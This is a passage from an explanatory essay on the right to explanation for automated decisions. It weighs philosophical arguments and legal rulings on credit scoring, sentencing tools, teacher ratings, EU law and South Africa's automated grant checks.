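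But Lazar also wants decisions made "for the right reasons", so he thinks developers should, where possible, build models that let people see how much each feature contributed to a decision. He compares a community that relies on an inscrutable model to someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the horoscope reader succeeds by luck, while a community may have good evidence that its model is reliable. Even so, the community can't endorse or reject the considerations behind the decisions made in its name, however accurate the model is.

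### Could results and appeals serve the same interests?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people can have a right to them. An explanation should identify something that made a difference to the decision, which may be impossible to find in a complex model. Sometimes people also want to know why it mattered. A rejected mortgage applicant may learn that her short borrowing history counted against her, but still want to know whether the lender treats a long history as a sign of responsibility or merely of wealth. Taylor thinks it makes little sense to ask a machine for its motives. Meeting such demands would also mean examining institutions far more closely than anyone examined bank managers.

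Taylor therefore proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, whatever goes on inside it. This works well for detecting harm to groups, but Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well it serves the other interests, including people's control over their own lives. The lender's staff chose to use borrowing history and can be asked why, which weakens the point about motives. Taylor replies that companies often keep such reasons secret, but the law can require companies to disclose them.

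Appeals substitute for reasons better in some settings than in others. If a welfare agency stops a payment, an official can reconsider the whole case under criteria written in law. The claimant knows what she has to prove, and the official can correct the mistake without finding out why the model made it. A lender, by contrast, may have no criteria apart from its model. An applicant who doesn't know what counted against her can't tell whether an appeal is worthwhile or what evidence to bring.

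Lazar also answers London's comparison of opaque AI to treatments that work for unknown reasons. He argues that medicine has three advantages: trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same result. A benefits agency trying to cut spending may have none of these. This limits the analogy, but it also implies that better trials and institutions would weaken the case for explanations.

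Another objection is that human officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Both philosophers respond by asking for less. Lazar says that officials can report the procedure they followed, the evidence they used and the rationale they gave, without analysing their private motives. Vredenburgh points to discrimination law, which often starts from statistical disparities because motives are hard to detect. Both answers are sensible, but if people don't need an official's real motives, it is harder to insist that they always need a model's reasons.

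The loss of accuracy is more troubling, because it may harm people who gain nothing from the explanation. Suppose an opaque model makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 child-protection referrals, and the best readable model makes 600. Requiring the readable one would let every family see how the county reached its assessment, but it would add 100 mistakes, some of which would leave children in dangerous homes. Those children could reasonably reject the requirement by Vredenburgh's own test.

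She tries to avoid the conflict by letting institutions decide with the complex model and explain with simple rules, but this brings back the problem of inaccurate explanations. If a readable model performs just as well, there is no conflict. Where the complex model does perform better and mistakes are grave, the right to an explanation should sometimes give way. The deployer would then owe affected people a stronger appeal process, with a new decision by someone who can give reasons.

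### What American courts have required

The US Constitution forbids government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court applied this rule to George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first giving him a hearing. The Court weighed three things: how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistaken decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost of those safeguards to the government. It decided that the government did not have to hold a hearing before stopping the payments, as long as Eldridge could have one afterward.

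This test appears to favour accurate systems, because a lower risk of error weakens the case for more procedure. However, the justices were wary of error statistics. The reversal rates before them ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether the denominator was all decisions or only those that claimants had appealed at a late stage. Claimants could also add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then in the file. The same two problems affect the 90% figure for nH Predict.

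An agency could address the risk of error by testing its model on a good sample of cases, without knowing how the model works. But the procedure the Court approved in *Mathews* included reasons. Before stopping payments, the agency told claimants its provisional view and its grounds, let them see the file and invited a written reply. The case is therefore poor authority for replacing reasons with a low error rate.

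Wisconsin's supreme court required much less in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check his COMPAS score without knowing the formula. The court answered that he could check the answers and public records that went into it. It barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it ordered that reports containing the score carry written warnings. These state that:

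- the vendor keeps the weighting of the factors secret;
- the score describes groups of offenders, not the individual;
- some studies suggest that the tool rates minority offenders as too risky;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A court can comply with this ruling without knowing anything about how COMPAS reaches a score, as the first warning makes clear. A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful, but not how far to discount a particular score. Given Green's findings on human oversight, there is little reason to expect judges to discount scores by the right amount.

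Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, SAS's software for estimating a teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and planned to dismiss those with low scores. SAS kept the software secret, and the district did not check the results. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to confirm that their scores were correct. A data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could get a teacher dismissed. Each score also depended on other teachers' results, so a teacher could not verify her own score without their data.

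The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. The Constitution lets governments use blunt tools, but these teachers were entitled to a chance to check how the tool had been applied to them. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

To meet this standard, a district would have to let an independent expert rerun the calculation on the original data. Rerunning a program doesn't require understanding it, so even a neural network could pass. The check would catch a wrong input or a corrupted file, but it wouldn't show whether the factors behind a low score had anything to do with teaching.

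### Reasons for refusing credit

American credit law comes closer to requiring a model's reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Under the implementing regulation, these must be the principal reasons, and the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored.

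The commentary also suggests a way to find them. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 |

In this invented case, the lender would name length of employment first, then existing debt, but it wouldn't have to explain why short employment suggests a higher risk. So the applicant learns what counted against her, but not the justification that Vredenburgh thinks she needs to contest it.

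The method works because a traditional scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, which a neural network does not do. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator, told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It warned that lenders using after-the-fact explanations must be able to confirm that these are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on guidance, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

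A lender that has no idea which features led to a refusal can't comply. It needs evidence that the factors it names lowered the score, though it doesn't have to trace every calculation. Vredenburgh thinks this stricter treatment is right for credit. A single loan decision usually matters more than one employer's rejection, so she accepts that employers should have to explain their decisions only when there is evidence of discrimination.

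### What Europeans must be told

The European Union's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

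The court then had to decide what information is meaningful. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, rated her automatically. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she couldn't understand it. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. It must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*).

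A company can't automatically defeat the request by citing trade secrets. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming secrecy must take the matter to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. Loomis had no comparable procedure.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm can find this out with paired tests, so it could satisfy the ruling without tracing the computation, provided it reports what its own model does, not a rough copy. It is less certain whether two or three such changes amount to the "principles actually applied", especially if many features interact.

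In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, Pamuk warns that telling people what to change to get a different decision can increase an institution's power. Suppose a child-protection agency, relying on a model, tells parents that they would keep their child if they moved house or entered treatment. The parents then know what to do, but not whether the demand makes sense, and they can hardly refuse it. Pamuk would rather have governments justify the whole system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens. Parents facing the loss of a child need both kinds of explanation, because a public justification wouldn't tell them what to do next.

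The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires both accuracy and transparency from high-risk AI systems, which include those used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Developers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state the figures in the instructions, though the Act sets no minimum. They can meet this duty by testing. They must also make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, which is harder when the developers themselves can't interpret the model.

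When a deployer relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects someone, it must explain, if that person asks, the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer can describe the role without knowing how the system works internally. The Act doesn't define "main elements". If an official weighed the evidence independently, her own reasons may be enough, but if she simply adopted the system's score, the explanation would probably have to include what produced that score.

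Most of these duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in a separate part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so people may be unable to rely on it before December 2027. Until then, the data protection ruling is more useful to them than this right.

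### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa pays a Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 (about $23) a month to adults of working age who can't support themselves. The social security agency checked applicants against government databases and asked banks how much money had entered their accounts. It refused the grant if deposits in a month exceeded R624.

In January 2025 the High Court of South Africa declared both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The databases were out of date, so people appeared as employed or studying when they no longer were. The bank check treated every deposit as income, including one-off gifts and money the applicant was holding for someone else. The judge held that "income" in the regulations meant regular earnings from work, business or investments. He also found that the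 government had kept using the checks to limit the number of recipients and the cost.

The government's lawyers had argued that a scheme of this size needs protection against fraud and that no other method proved income as reliably. The judge agreed that safeguards were necessary but did not accept that these were reasonable. The challengers cited research from 2021 suggesting that the system wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million of 13 million. The judge did not need to adopt this estimate, which was based largely on the age of the unemployment data, because he could see that the bank check applied the wrong test once he knew that it counted every deposit.

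Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) presents the case as a warning about AI. The warning is fair, but the judgment describes simple automated checks rather than an opaque model. The agency could comply by using current records and asking what a deposit was for. If it used an opaque model instead, it would have to show that the model applied the legal meaning of income. A high rate of agreement with past decisions would not show this, because those decisions used the wrong meaning.

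The government appealed. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November. At the hearing, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the challengers put the database error rate at 33% and said that applicants lost 99% of their appeals to the authorities. The regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, so a woman wrongly listed as employed in an old record could not submit a letter showing that she had lost her job. The 99% figure therefore does not show that the first decisions were almost always right.
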